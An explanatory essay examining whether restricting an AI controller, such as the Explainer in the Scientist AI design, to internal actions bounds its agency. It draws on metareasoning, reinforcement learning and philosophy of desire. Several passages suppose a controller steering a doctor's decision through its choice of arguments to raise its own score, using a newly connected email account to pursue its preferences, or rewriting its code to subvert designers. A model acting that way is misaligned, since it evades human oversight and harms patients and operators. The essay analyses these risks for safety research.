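# Whether restricting a controller to internal actions bounds its agency

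## The controller and the argument that it cannot pursue goals in the world

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. In its simplest form, it runs the same sequence of steps on every input, so an easy question takes as much computing as a hard one. To avoid this waste, many AI systems add a controller, a second trained component that chooses which computations the first network performs, including what it examines next and when it stops. The first network, called the base network, produces the system's answer.

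AI safety researchers worry most about agents, which are, roughly, systems that act to bring about some states of affairs rather than others. A capable agent with the wrong aims could be dangerous. Training can make a controller very good at choosing, but it chooses only among computations, so it may seem that it could never pursue a goal in the world, however it was trained. Some proposals for safer AI rely on a similar conclusion.

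The simplest controllers decide when the base network stops. Suppose a network classifies a photograph by going over it repeatedly and revising its guess. After each pass, the controller chooses whether to make another pass or give an answer, so a clear photograph of a dog might get two passes and a blurred one twenty. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists many such designs under "adaptive computation" and argues that they reach a given accuracy with less computation than networks that always make the same number of passes.

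Other controllers route inputs through the base network. In a mixture-of-experts network, the base network consists of many sub-networks, and a small controller sends each input to a few of them while the rest stay idle. A question about French verbs and one about protein folding may then run through largely different sub-networks.

The most powerful controllers propose the next line of reasoning. In *On Learning to Think*, Schmidhuber (2015) described an early design that paired a network that had learned to predict its surroundings with a controller that learned to query it and use the replies in planning. Schmidhuber's system also acted on an outside environment. The kind of controller at issue here lacks that ability but keeps the queries. It can suggest "consider whether the trial was randomised", and the base network works out what follows.

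The terms for describing such a controller come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An action is one of the options open to the controller at a given moment, such as "run another pass" or "stop". A policy is the rule that selects an action based on the current situation. A reward is a number the training procedure uses to score what the policy did. The procedure then adjusts the policy to make actions that scored well more likely.

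An internal action is a choice intended to affect only the state of the computation, such as running a step, reading memory or stopping. A world-directed goal concerns what happens outside the machine, such as a patient recovering or a company's share price rising. "Finish in under ten steps" is not a world-directed goal, because it is about the computation.

### The value of a computation

Decision theorists asked how a reasoner should choose what to compute long before anyone trained neural networks to do it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson noted that one could treat the choice as a decision problem and I. J. Good independently suggested using the idea to steer search in chess. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the version with many computations in sequence and tested it on the board game Othello.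 They distinguished the object-level decision, which picks an action to carry out in the world, from the metalevel decision, which picks what to think about first and is the problem a controller solves.

In the formulation that Hay and colleagues give, there are several options with unknown utilities. The controller can run computations, each at a cost $c$, and each returns a result that bears on those utilities. Write $s$ for the list of results so far and $\mu_i(s)$ for the expected utility of option $i$ given those results. Every computation brings a reward of $-c$. Stopping brings the expected utility of whichever option then looks best. The net value of running one computation and then deciding is therefore

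$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(s')\right] - \max_i \mu_i(s) - c,$$

where $s'$ is the list with the new result added. In words: the expected value of the best decision after the computation, minus the value of the best decision now, minus the cost.

Suppose a doctor believes a drug has a 0.6 probability of working. Treating has a value of +1 if the drug works and −1 if it does not, and not treating has a value of 0. Without further computation, the best decision is to treat, which has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Now suppose a computation would determine for certain whether the drug works. The doctor would treat if it does, for a value of 1, and withhold the drug if it does not, for a value of 0, which raises the expected value to 0.6. If running the computation subtracts 0.1 from that value, its net value is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the controller should run it.

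Most computations are less conclusive, and they show why the problem calls for planning. For example, the controller might have only a rough simulation that gives the right verdict six times in ten. A favourable verdict raises the belief to about 0.69, and the doctor still treats. An unfavourable verdict lowers it to 0.5, where treating has an expected value of 0, the same as withholding. A single run is therefore worth nothing on its own, because neither verdict makes withholding better than treating. But two unfavourable runs lower the belief to 0.4, where treating has an expected value of −0.2, so withholding avoids that loss. Two unfavourable runs occur with probability 0.24, which makes the average gain 0.048. If each run reduces the payoff by 0.01 and the controller makes the second only after an unfavourable first result, the plan reduces the payoff by about 0.015 on average, which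 is less than the gain.

A controller that looks one step ahead stops at once here, while one that looks two steps ahead goes on. Hay and colleagues make the general point that the one-step rule tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation to include the benefit of continuing optimally afterwards. So a good controller restricted to internal actions still plans over sequences of steps, and reinforcement learning is a natural way to train it to do so.

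The payoffs of +1 and −1 are for what happens to a patient, outside the machine. Computing itself has only costs, so the controller gains anything only because someone eventually acts on the result. The stakes of that decision also limit how much computing is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal controller runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about the drug is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the average can be at most four computations at a cost of 0.1 each, or forty at 0.01, though a single run can go longer.

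The theory assumes that computations do not affect the outside world. In *Learning to select computations*, the states of the problem are beliefs, the actions change those beliefs, and computations "have no external effects". Hay and colleagues make a related point by contrasting the metalevel problem with a bandit problem, in which a decision-maker learns about options by trying them. Trying a bad drug on a patient does harm, whereas simulating a bad drug normally uses the same resources as simulating a good one. The assumption is a sensible way to build a tractable theory, but it is a stipulation that nobody established by observing how running computers affect their surroundings.

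### The Scientist AI design

The question matters in practice because of a design called the Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, is developing it with colleagues at LawZero, a research organisation he founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents. The system is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. Given a question, some context and a candidate answer, it returns the probability that the answer is right. It keeps no memory between questions.

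An instant answer to a hard question will often be poor, so the 2025 proposal lets the system deliberate for a variable length of time. While deliberating, the system generates explanations, arguments and proofs, and one suggested training objective favours short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the final answer. This deliberation process means that the design contains a controller.

The later version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), calls the base network the Predictor and the controller the Explainer. The Predictor assigns probabilities to statements. The Explainer is a trained model that proposes a small set of statements worth considering for the question at hand, and it can also propose how they are connected, for example as a chain of argument. The Predictor judges each of them, and the system averages over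 the possibilities. *The Scientist AI*, a plain-language outline of the same project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator.

Suppose the question is whether a drug works, given a published trial. The Explainer proposes the statement "the trial assigned patients at random". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.75, and it puts the chance that the drug works at 0.7 if the statement is true and 0.3 if it is false. The average is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the Explainer had instead proposed "the manufacturer left a second trial unpublished", a perfectly consistent Predictor would still have reached 0.6, because the rules of probability give the same average whichever statement is used to split the cases. A real Predictor is only approximately consistent. It might return 0.45 using the second statement,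 and a doctor who follows the sums above would then withhold the drug.

So the Explainer is useful because the Predictor is imperfect, and any influence it has over the answer, apart from chance in sampling, also comes from that imperfection. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a device for computational efficiency and deny that it is an independent source of truth.

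The two parts also have different safety requirements. Fornasiere and colleagues require strict neutrality only of the estimator. They write that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator evaluates them neutrally. Ordinary program code surrounds both parts and includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. The design thus allows for a controller that might not be neutral, so its safety depends a good deal on how much a component in that position could do.

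### The argument in four premises

The idea that a system that only computes is safer than one that acts predates the Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI developers should build tools instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. In the formulation quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. Karnofsky held that nearly all existing software lets a programmer keep the calculation and leave out the execution, and that it is a category error to say the resulting program "wants" something.

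That case concerned whole programs and their outputs. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies by looking at what happens inside them. It argues that a tool that can choose what to attend to, how long to compute and which memory to consult will outperform one that cannot, and that reinforcement learning is often the way to train those choices. Developers who want good tools will therefore put learned decision-makers into them. Anyone who still holds that the tool is safe now needs to explain why such a decision-maker is harmless inside a program that only answers questions.

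Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal contains the core of this argument, in a passage about isolating training from the real world. They grant that one could in principle apply reinforcement learning to a system's hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns. Even then, they argue, each instance's environment would remain "static and confined to the computer", so real-world agency would not arise. The remark is about tuning settings, but the same reasoning applies directly to a controller, which picks computations.

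1. The controller's only actions are internal actions.
2. Pursuing a goal requires actions that can affect what the goal is about.
3. Internal actions do not affect the world outside the machine.
4. Nothing in the controller's training favours effects on the world.

Therefore the controller cannot pursue world-directed goals.

These premises contain two arguments. Premises 1 to 3 form an argument from lack of means, which is the one that supports the claim that the controller "cannot" pursue goals in the world. They entail the conclusion without premise 4, and they do not mention training. If they are true, the controller would be unable to act on any aim it acquired in training, even a malicious one.

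Premise 4 is an argument from lack of motive. Training shapes a controller toward whatever raises the score, and if no effect on the world ever raises the score, nothing in training rewards seeking such effects. This argument can hold even if the controller turns out to have some influence on the world. But it does not show that the controller cannot pursue goals there, because a trained system can acquire an aim that nobody rewarded if the aim happened to go along with good scores during training. The 2026 paper's argument about the Predictor allows for this possibility. It requires consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on the downstream effects of the system's answers, and Bengio and colleagues then prove an upper bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor. They argue that the bound is small under stated assumptions, but not that it is zero.

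Fornasiere and colleagues count affordances, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness among the three properties that make up agency. A clever system with goals but no affordances "cannot affect the world", and one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. The phrase about hyperparameters combines a point about means, that the environment is confined to the computer, with a point about motive, that the environment is static, so nothing the system does can change the data on which training scores it. A designer could build an environment with either property alone.

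Three objections challenge different parts of the argument. The first, aimed at premise 4, is that a controller's reward may depend on events outside the machine. The theory described earlier gives this objection some support, because the payoff for good computing is the payoff of a real decision. Training can replace that payoff with a substitute based on old records, which no answer can alter, or it can use what actually happens to the patient. Premise 4 is plausible in the first case and much harder to defend in the second.

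Another objection, against premise 3, is that people act on the answers the controller helps to shape. Bengio and colleagues accept this point for question-answering systems in general, and say that even a pure oracle may therefore count as an agent that deals with the world indirectly. That concession comes just before the passage on hyperparameters, which suggests that the 2025 proposal relies more on lack of motive than on lack of means. The concession does not settle how much of the influence belongs to the controller, which only chooses what the base network considers.

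A different objection to premise 3 comes from physics. A computation takes time, draws power and occupies hardware that other programs may share, so choosing to run one more step affects the world outside the machine even if nobody reads the answer.

The three objections leave premise 1 largely intact, partly because of how it is worded. It defines an internal action by its intended effect, and a designer can guarantee what an action is for by choosing the controller's options. The argument depends entirely on premise 3 for what the action actually brings about. None of the objections challenges premise 2, but premise 2 does not specify how much an action must be able to affect before a system counts as pursuing anything.

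The objections are stronger together than separately. Suppose the doctor decides whether to treat based on the system's probability, and the Explainer's training score depends on how the patients fare. The Explainer can then change the doctor's decision, and therefore its own score, by choosing whether to bring up the randomisation or the unpublished trial. This gives the controller both a way to affect the world and an incentive to do so, even though every action it takes is still a computation.

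## What counts as an internal action

Premise 1 defines an internal action by its intended effect, but intentions don't help much in deciding which options a controller should have. A designer who lets the Explainer look up a trial on a registry's website intends only to change what the system knows, even though the lookup sends a request to someone else's computer. A usable test has to be based on how the system's parts are connected or on what the action does, and at least three such tests are possible.

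An action is internal by place if its immediate effect is inside the hardware that runs the system. It is internal by interface if it is not on the list of output commands, such as "show the answer" or "send a message". It is internal by cause if it can affect the outside world only through the declared answer, the output the system officially exists to give.

The interface test is the easiest to apply, because anyone with the code can read the list of available actions. Bengio and colleagues rely on something like it when they write that the Scientist AI's "actions" are "strictly limited to computing probabilistic answers". That describes which actions the machine can choose, but not what else happens when it carries one out.

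The causal test is the hardest to apply, but it is the only one that would make premise 3 true, apart from whatever the answer itself does. Write $C$ for the controller's choice, $Y$ for the declared answer and $W$ for any variable outside the machine. The choice is internal by cause if, for all values of the three,

$$P(W \mid do(C=c),\, do(Y=y)) = P(W \mid do(Y=y)).$$

Here "do" means that an experimenter sets a variable's value instead of observing it. The condition is that, with the answer fixed, changing the controller's choice changes nothing outside the system. Suppose an engineer makes the system return 0.6 for the drug whether the Explainer brought up the randomisation or the unpublished trial. The Explainer's choice meets the condition if the doctor and everything else outside the system behave the same way in both cases.

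### Where reinforcement learning draws the line

Reinforcement learning has its own boundary between an agent and its environment. Sutton and Barto place it at the limit of the agent's absolute control in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, however well the agent understands it. A robot's motors are therefore part of the environment. The reward calculation is too, even when it runs in the same machine as the agent, because an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task.

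Sutton and Barto also allow that some actions may be "totally mental or computational", such as choosing what to think about or where to focus attention. A training algorithm handles "run another pass" exactly as it handles "turn the wheel left", and nothing in the formalism marks either action as harmless. By the rule about control, the base network lies in the controller's environment, because the Explainer can propose "the trial assigned patients at random" but cannot dictate the probability that the Predictor returns. Sutton and Barto mention that engineers call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, and in those terms the base network is the plant.

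The line between agent and environment can also be drawn in different places. One of the textbook's exercises is about where a driver's actions begin. They could be muscle twitches, pressure on the pedals, the turning force at the tyres, or decisions about where to go, and the reader has to consider whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that researchers can treat a pre-processing step as part of the agent or as part of the environment, and that the value of a situation changes with the choice. The same analysis can then give different performance guarantees for the same problem. Jiang proposes an analysis whose guarantees do not depend on where the boundary is drawn. A safety guarantee for a controller should probably meet the same standard, because redrawing the boundary does not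 make the machine safer.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, treat mental actions as a separate category. Their model splits the situation into an environment state and a thought state. An environment action may change the environment state and earn a reward, but it does not change the thought state. A thought action changes only the thought state and earns no reward. Thinking can therefore affect the environment only through the environment action the agent takes afterwards, which is the causal definition with an action in place of the answer.

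Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy in this model never thinks. The model multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor, say 0.9, for every step of delay, so two thoughts before collecting a reward of 10 reduce its value to 8.1. An optimal policy avoids this loss by acting at once. Thinking helps during training because the policy is still imperfect and a thought can move the agent to a state from which it acts better.

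Two of their simplifying assumptions show how hard it is to isolate thinking from the outside world, since a thought that changes nothing there can still affect when something happens. They require that no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent might think just to delay a penalty. At the same discount, a penalty of 10 that comes five steps later counts as only 5.9. They also assume that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks. They accept this for board games and text but call it problematic for autonomous driving, where waiting has consequences.

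### From stopping early to choosing the training data

The definitions match for simple controllers but diverge as a controller gets more options. The table applies them to seven actions a designer might permit.

| Action | By place | By interface | By cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | internal | internal, unless stopping also releases the answer | internal, if timing has no effect |
| Writing to scratch memory | internal | internal | internal, if nothing else reads the memory |
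| Generating a line of reasoning | internal | internal | internal, if nobody reads the reasoning |
| Reading a stored document | internal | internal | internal |
| Querying a live website | external | depends on the list | external |
| Asking for a new data label | external | depends on the list | external |
| Choosing the next training batch | internal | internal | internal, if later answers count as declared |

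If internal actions are defined by place, the boundary falls at the live website, but the training batch counts as internal again. If they are defined by interface, the boundary is wherever the author of the list put it, which may not be anywhere in this series. If they are defined by cause, the boundary can fall as early as the line of reasoning, or earlier if the timing of the answer matters.

Stopping is not always a purely internal action, because in many designs it also sends out the answer. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for classifying systems built on language models, treats submitting a final answer as an external action. For one puzzle-solving system it describes, this is the only external action. A designer can keep stopping from counting as an output by having separate code release the answer.

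A line of reasoning stays inside the hardware unless somebody reads it, but people often do. If the doctor sees the Explainer's arguments next to the probability, a vivid argument may change the treatment even though the probability stays at 0.6. The designer could restore the causal definition by declaring the reasoning to be part of the answer. That would be honest, but it would widen the one channel that the definition permits.

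*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* suggests using controllability to distinguish a stored document from a live website. The live Wikipedia is external because other users may change it unexpectedly, whereas an offline copy that only the agent can write to is internal memory. Similarly, running code in the system's own virtual environment is internal, but running it on an outside machine, which may have security holes, is external. This test is close to Sutton and Barto's rule and usually gives sensible results. However, it is the wrong test for safety, because it depends on whether outsiders can disturb the agent's resources, while premise 3 is about whether the agent can disturb outsiders. Reading a one-way feed of share prices may affect nobody, even though the agent can't control the feed. And if the agent keeps a private notes file, information gets out as soon as an engineer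 opens it, even though the file is wholly under the agent's control.

The framework's "internal" actions also include drastic ones, such as retraining the language model and rewriting the agent's own code. The paper warns that rewriting its code could let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

Querying a website can have side effects, even though it seems like reading. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, classes requests that only retrieve a page as "safe". A passage quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* explains that a safe request may still add a line to a log that eventually fills up and crashes the server, or charge an advertiser's account. According to the standard, the request still counts as safe because the client did not ask for the extra behaviour and so is not accountable for it. This definition, like the one in premise 1, is based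 on intended effect, which makes it fair for assigning blame but poor for predicting what will happen.

Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, described a case where the difference mattered. Google had released Web Accelerator, a program that loaded links in advance so that pages would open faster. Users noticed it doing this inside password-protected applications, where following every link could mean clicking every "delete this" link. It also bypassed the confirmation pop-up. Under the HTTP standard, retrieval requests should only retrieve, and the accelerator sent only retrieval requests.

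Ordinary reading also has effects if there is enough of it. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, published an account by Wikimedia staff of bots that copy images in bulk to supply AI models. Bots produced 65% of the site's most expensive traffic, and staff spent a significant amount of their time responding to it. A single lookup by an Explainer has a negligible effect, but a deployed system might make millions of them.

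The same query can also be an observation at one time and an action at another. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. Suppose a website ranks pages by how often people request them. A controller that doesn't know this queries the site to read it. A controller that has learned about the ranking could send the same query to push a page upward, and the list of permitted commands would be the same in both cases.

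Requesting a label means getting information from outside the system. If the training data are patient records, a label might be whether a patient recovered, and someone has to phone the patient or run a test to find out. Choosing the next training batch from records already on disk requires nothing like this, so it is internal by place. But the batch changes the network, which affects every later answer. The causal definition permits effects through the declared answer, so a designer has to decide whether that means the answer to the current question or all the answers the system will ever give.

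### Why the permitted list tends to grow

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses "internal" far more loosely, sorting a network's choices by the stage at which they operate. Actions internal to a computation include attending to part of an input, consulting a memory and deciding how long to run. Actions internal to training include setting the size of each adjustment to the network and choosing which examples to learn from. Actions internal to data selection include requesting new labels and searching for new images or videos, and actions internal to design include choosing the number of layers and other hyperparameters. A web search for training images therefore counts as internal to data selection, although it fails the tests of place and cause.

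This usage rests on the claim that no "hard Cartesian boundary" divides an algorithm from its environment. On this view, many layers lead outward from the algorithm's core to the most distant parts of its surroundings, and each further layer that the algorithm can model and control lets it do more. The argument is persuasive about performance, but engineers can still build a boundary if they accept that it will limit what the algorithm can do. A computer with no network connection, for example, has a fairly hard one.

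Most of the listed actions still seem harmless when considered individually. A network that picks its own learning rate, or decides which cat photographs to study next, is very far from acting autonomously in the world. A designer may get a good deal of safety just by keeping the options narrow, but this assumes that they will stay narrow.

The essay's performance argument is a reason to doubt that. Its example is an image classifier that gains one kind of action at a time. Attention makes the classifier more accurate, and choosing which stored images to study makes it learn better. Requesting particular kinds of image helps more, and searching Google Images for the most informative one helps even more. The later additions are feedback from users and automatic tuning of the network's own design. The same reasoning applies at every step, although searching Google Images takes the classifier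 outside the boundary when that boundary is drawn by place.

One general argument for the sequence is that a system with extra actions can always leave them unused, so it should do at least as well as a system without them. According to the essay, this requires enough data for the system to learn when not to use the extra actions, and a long enough horizon for it to benefit from exploring. By the essay's own account, such systems are also harder to build, can need much more computing to train, and use up data in learning the additional choices. A developer with a small budget might reasonably stop early in the sequence.

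The gains from letting a learner choose what to ask can be largest when its choices affect the outside world. The essay cites a toy problem in which choosing what to ask reduces the number of labels needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Suppose a drug works above some threshold dose between 0 and 1, and patients respond without any randomness. Locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes roughly a thousand patients if doses are random, but only ten if the learner always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Each of those ten labels requires giving a patient a dose that the learner chose.

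*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the boundary can weaken even if nobody adds to the list. Many current AI agents consist of a learned core that writes text and a conventional program around it that turns the text into effects. The paper calls the division between them the Cartesian cut. Where the cut is strong, the rules for stopping, retrying, storing memories and using tools are in the surrounding program, where engineers can read and change them. When developers train the core by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, the core learns its own patterns for when to stop and what to remember. The format of the commands stays the same, but the written rules control less of the agent's behavior. The paper predicts that this drift will continue unless developers deliberately resist it.

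A learned controller is already a step in that direction, because training produces a stopping rule that an engineer might otherwise have written by hand. The cut is also a feature of the running system, regardless of how the core was trained, so we can't infer from a strong cut at run time who chose the training batches or requested the labels.

### Internal according to which model

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires choices that the system itself does not determine. One choice is where to draw the system's boundary. For a learning program, an observer could include the random-number generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers. Another is which variables to put in the causal model, a diagram of what affects what, which is used to judge whether the system is the source of its own actions.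 They take this point from earlier work by Kenton and others on finding agents in causal models. Two plausible sets of variables can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later research.

If they are right, calling an action "internal" means little until someone supplies a model, but not every model is adequate. Abel and colleagues describe the choices as arbitrary, which may be fair when deciding what to call an agent. Whether a website's log gains a line when the Explainer looks something up, however, does not depend on anyone's frame. A model without the log is missing an arrow, so an action that passes the causal test in that model may fail it in the world. Web Accelerator is an example. In the natural model of the web, following a link just fetches a page, but applications that other people had written contained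 an arrow from fetching to deleting.

The choice of definition therefore determines which premise needs the most support. If "internal" refers to the interface, premise 1 is easy to establish and the argument depends almost entirely on premise 3. If it refers to cause, premise 3 follows almost at once, except for answers, and premise 1 becomes an empirical claim about a particular machine in particular surroundings. Engineers can test that claim by forcing the controller's choice while holding the answer fixed, then looking for differences outside, but they will find differences only in things they thought to measure. The result can also go out of date without any change to the code, since a file of scratch notes stops being internal once somebody starts to read it.

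## What it means to pursue a goal, and to bound the pursuit

According to premise 2, pursuing a goal requires actions that can affect what the goal is about. This is less obvious than it sounds, because "having a goal" covers several things that usually occur together in people, and a machine can have some of them without the rest.

### Four senses of having a goal

A system represents an outcome, such as "the patient recovers", if one of its internal states stands for that outcome in its calculations. The Predictor does this whenever it estimates the probability of recovery. A system prefers recovery if it ranks recovery above the alternatives. It is disposed to act for recovery if it would choose whichever option it expects to make recovery more likely. It is able to bring recovery about if one of its options really would make recovery more likely.

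Preferring an outcome, being disposed to act for it and being able to affect it don't always occur together. A fan watching a match on television prefers one result but can't affect it. Someone who keeps pressing the button of a broken lift is disposed to act, and does act, but can't make the lift come. A toddler next to the plug of a hospital computer can shut it down without knowing what it is.

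Philosophers often explain the difference between representing and preferring by "direction of fit". According to *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017), when a belief does not match the world, the belief should change, but when a desire does not match the world, the world should change. The Predictor's probabilities are supposed to work only like beliefs. If a patient gets worse, the estimate should fall, and nothing in the system should favour making the old estimate come true.

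Premise 2 is about ability, the last of the four senses. It leaves open whether a system with no ability to affect an outcome could still prefer that outcome or be disposed to bring it about. That matters for safety because an engineer can add abilities later.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, beings who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, and can spend all morning hoping for sun. But they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior", in a passage quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), and are not even disposed to behave.

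Strawson was arguing against the theory that a desire is a disposition to act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls the most widely held view. In its more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. If the Weather Watchers really want sun, the theory is wrong. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against the theory but finds little argument for Strawson's own proposal, which ties wanting to pleasure.

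Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker defend the link between desire and action by denying that the Weather Watchers have desires. On their account, as the blog post summarises it, someone who desires an outcome must have available at least one kind of act that they do not regard as useless for getting it. This is close to premise 2, but it is about wanting an outcome instead of pursuing it.

The post replies that desires resemble forces. If somebody destroys a compass and brings a new one a few minutes later, we don't conclude that the magnetic field vanished in between. The post uses this example against the related claim that a desire ends once a person thinks it is satisfied, but the reasoning seems to extend to someone who loses the means to act and then regains them. It gives less support for attributing desires to the Weather Watchers, who never had the means to act. The post grants that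 we would have no reason to attribute desires to beings whose desires never show.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, sides with Strawson and collects human examples, such as wanting the past to have gone differently or wanting the sun to shine on some remote future date. One could object that people with such wishes would act if they believed they had a way to, and so are disposed to act after all. Milligan answers by limiting what can count as triggering a disposition. One limit, taken from Strawson, is that the trigger cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a pile of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would do so if someone first arranged it into an opera lover. But a paralysed person, on Milligan's account, is already an agent and keeps dispositions that do not lead to actions.

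Suppose training has given a controller a ranking of outcomes in the world but no way to affect them. An engineer later connects it to an email account, and it starts sending messages that promote the outcomes it ranks highly. Whether it was disposed to do so all along depends on whether the engineer created an agent or gave an existing one a new tool. The controller seems closer to the paralysed person than to the chemicals, because it already selects actions by their expected results and the email account only gives it more actions to choose from. It might need more training to use email well, though, which makes the comparison less exact.

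The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this commits him to the possibility of desires in a creature that can neither move nor feel, which many people will find outlandish. Reinforcement learning is an unusually literal fit for the theory. If a training program raises the score whenever it records a recovery, then a representation of recovery is driving reward-based learning. But that representation may be in the program that calculates the reward, which Sutton and Barto place outside the agent, and the learning stops when training does. The desire, if there is one, may therefore belong to the whole training setup rather than to the controller it produces.

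The Weather Watchers are not a counterexample to Premise 2 if "pursue" has its ordinary meaning, because a being that only hopes for sun is not pursuing it. But the premise is less reassuring than it seems, because it is compatible with a controller that has preferences about the world and would act on them as soon as somebody supplied the means.

### A machine without outputs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a mathematical counterpart to the Weather Watchers. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of choosing actions when one can't see the full state of the world.) They start with a machine that receives inputs and moves between internal states by a fixed rule, which may involve chance. An observer interprets the machine by matching each internal state to a belief about some hidden part of a world. The interpretation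 is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires whenever an input arrives and the state changes.

The observer can also match each internal state to an action and specify how those actions change the hidden world. None of this has to match the machine's real surroundings. Biehl and Virgo point out that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences a world, although such actions "remain confined to the interpretation".

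For example, a sealed box might alternate between state A and state B at every tick, whatever input it receives. An observer could interpret A as believing that a lamp is off and switching it on, and B as believing that the lamp is on and switching it off. This interpretation is consistent even though there is no lamp, because the action in each state would make the next state's belief true.

The box is not yet an agent on Biehl and Virgo's definition. A system that only updates beliefs is a reasoner, with neither a goal nor actions to achieve one. An agent must also have outputs that are the best choices for some goal, given the beliefs that the interpretation assigns to it. These outputs need to be best only in the modelled world and need no actual effects, so a machine whose output wires lead nowhere could qualify.

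A controller does have outputs, since "run another pass" is a signal to the base network. An observer might therefore interpret its choices as serving some goal in an imagined outside world. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that every deterministic pattern of behaviour is the uniquely best one for some combination of environment and goal. The rule "always stop after three passes" is therefore uniquely best for some such combination, and in general for many. McGregor and colleagues question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents by asking what a system's behaviour is optimal for.

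Watching a controller is therefore not enough to show whether it pursues a goal in the world. A useful definition of pursuing a goal has to exclude some cases.

### Two definitions applied to the controller

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues define agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Affordances are the actions open to the system. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. They argue that the dangers they describe require all three, so eliminating any one would mitigate most kinds of risk from losing control of an AI.

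Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but not an ordinary classifier trained to give accurate probabilities. A classifier whose designers give one class twice the weight of another does have a preference, even though it only labels pictures. They also argue that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it. A network's trained weights can apparently serve that purpose, as they do in the skewed classifier, so wiping a controller's memory after every question would not remove a preference built in by training.

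By this definition, the Explainer has considerable intelligence, because its job is to plan a series of computations. It is also somewhat goal-directed, because it prefers some states of the Predictor, such as less uncertain ones, to others. Whether any of its preferences concern patients depends on its training. It has only a few affordances. Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI confined to an isolated computer keeps some through its human operators.

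Their main argument for minimal affordances is that each question has one correct probability given the world model, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. This argument also fits the Predictor better than the Explainer, whose task has no single correct answer. Dozens of statements may be equally worth considering before judging a drug, and the Explainer needs some way to choose among them. A designer could specify how often each statement should appear, for instance in proportion to a score, as some training methods mentioned in the 2025 proposal do. The safety of the choice would then depend on what the score rewarded.

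*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had had different effects. An engineer can test this by experiment. The paper's example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If somebody reverses the odds on the cheese, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

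We can also distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in how slippery the ice is, so it must have cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

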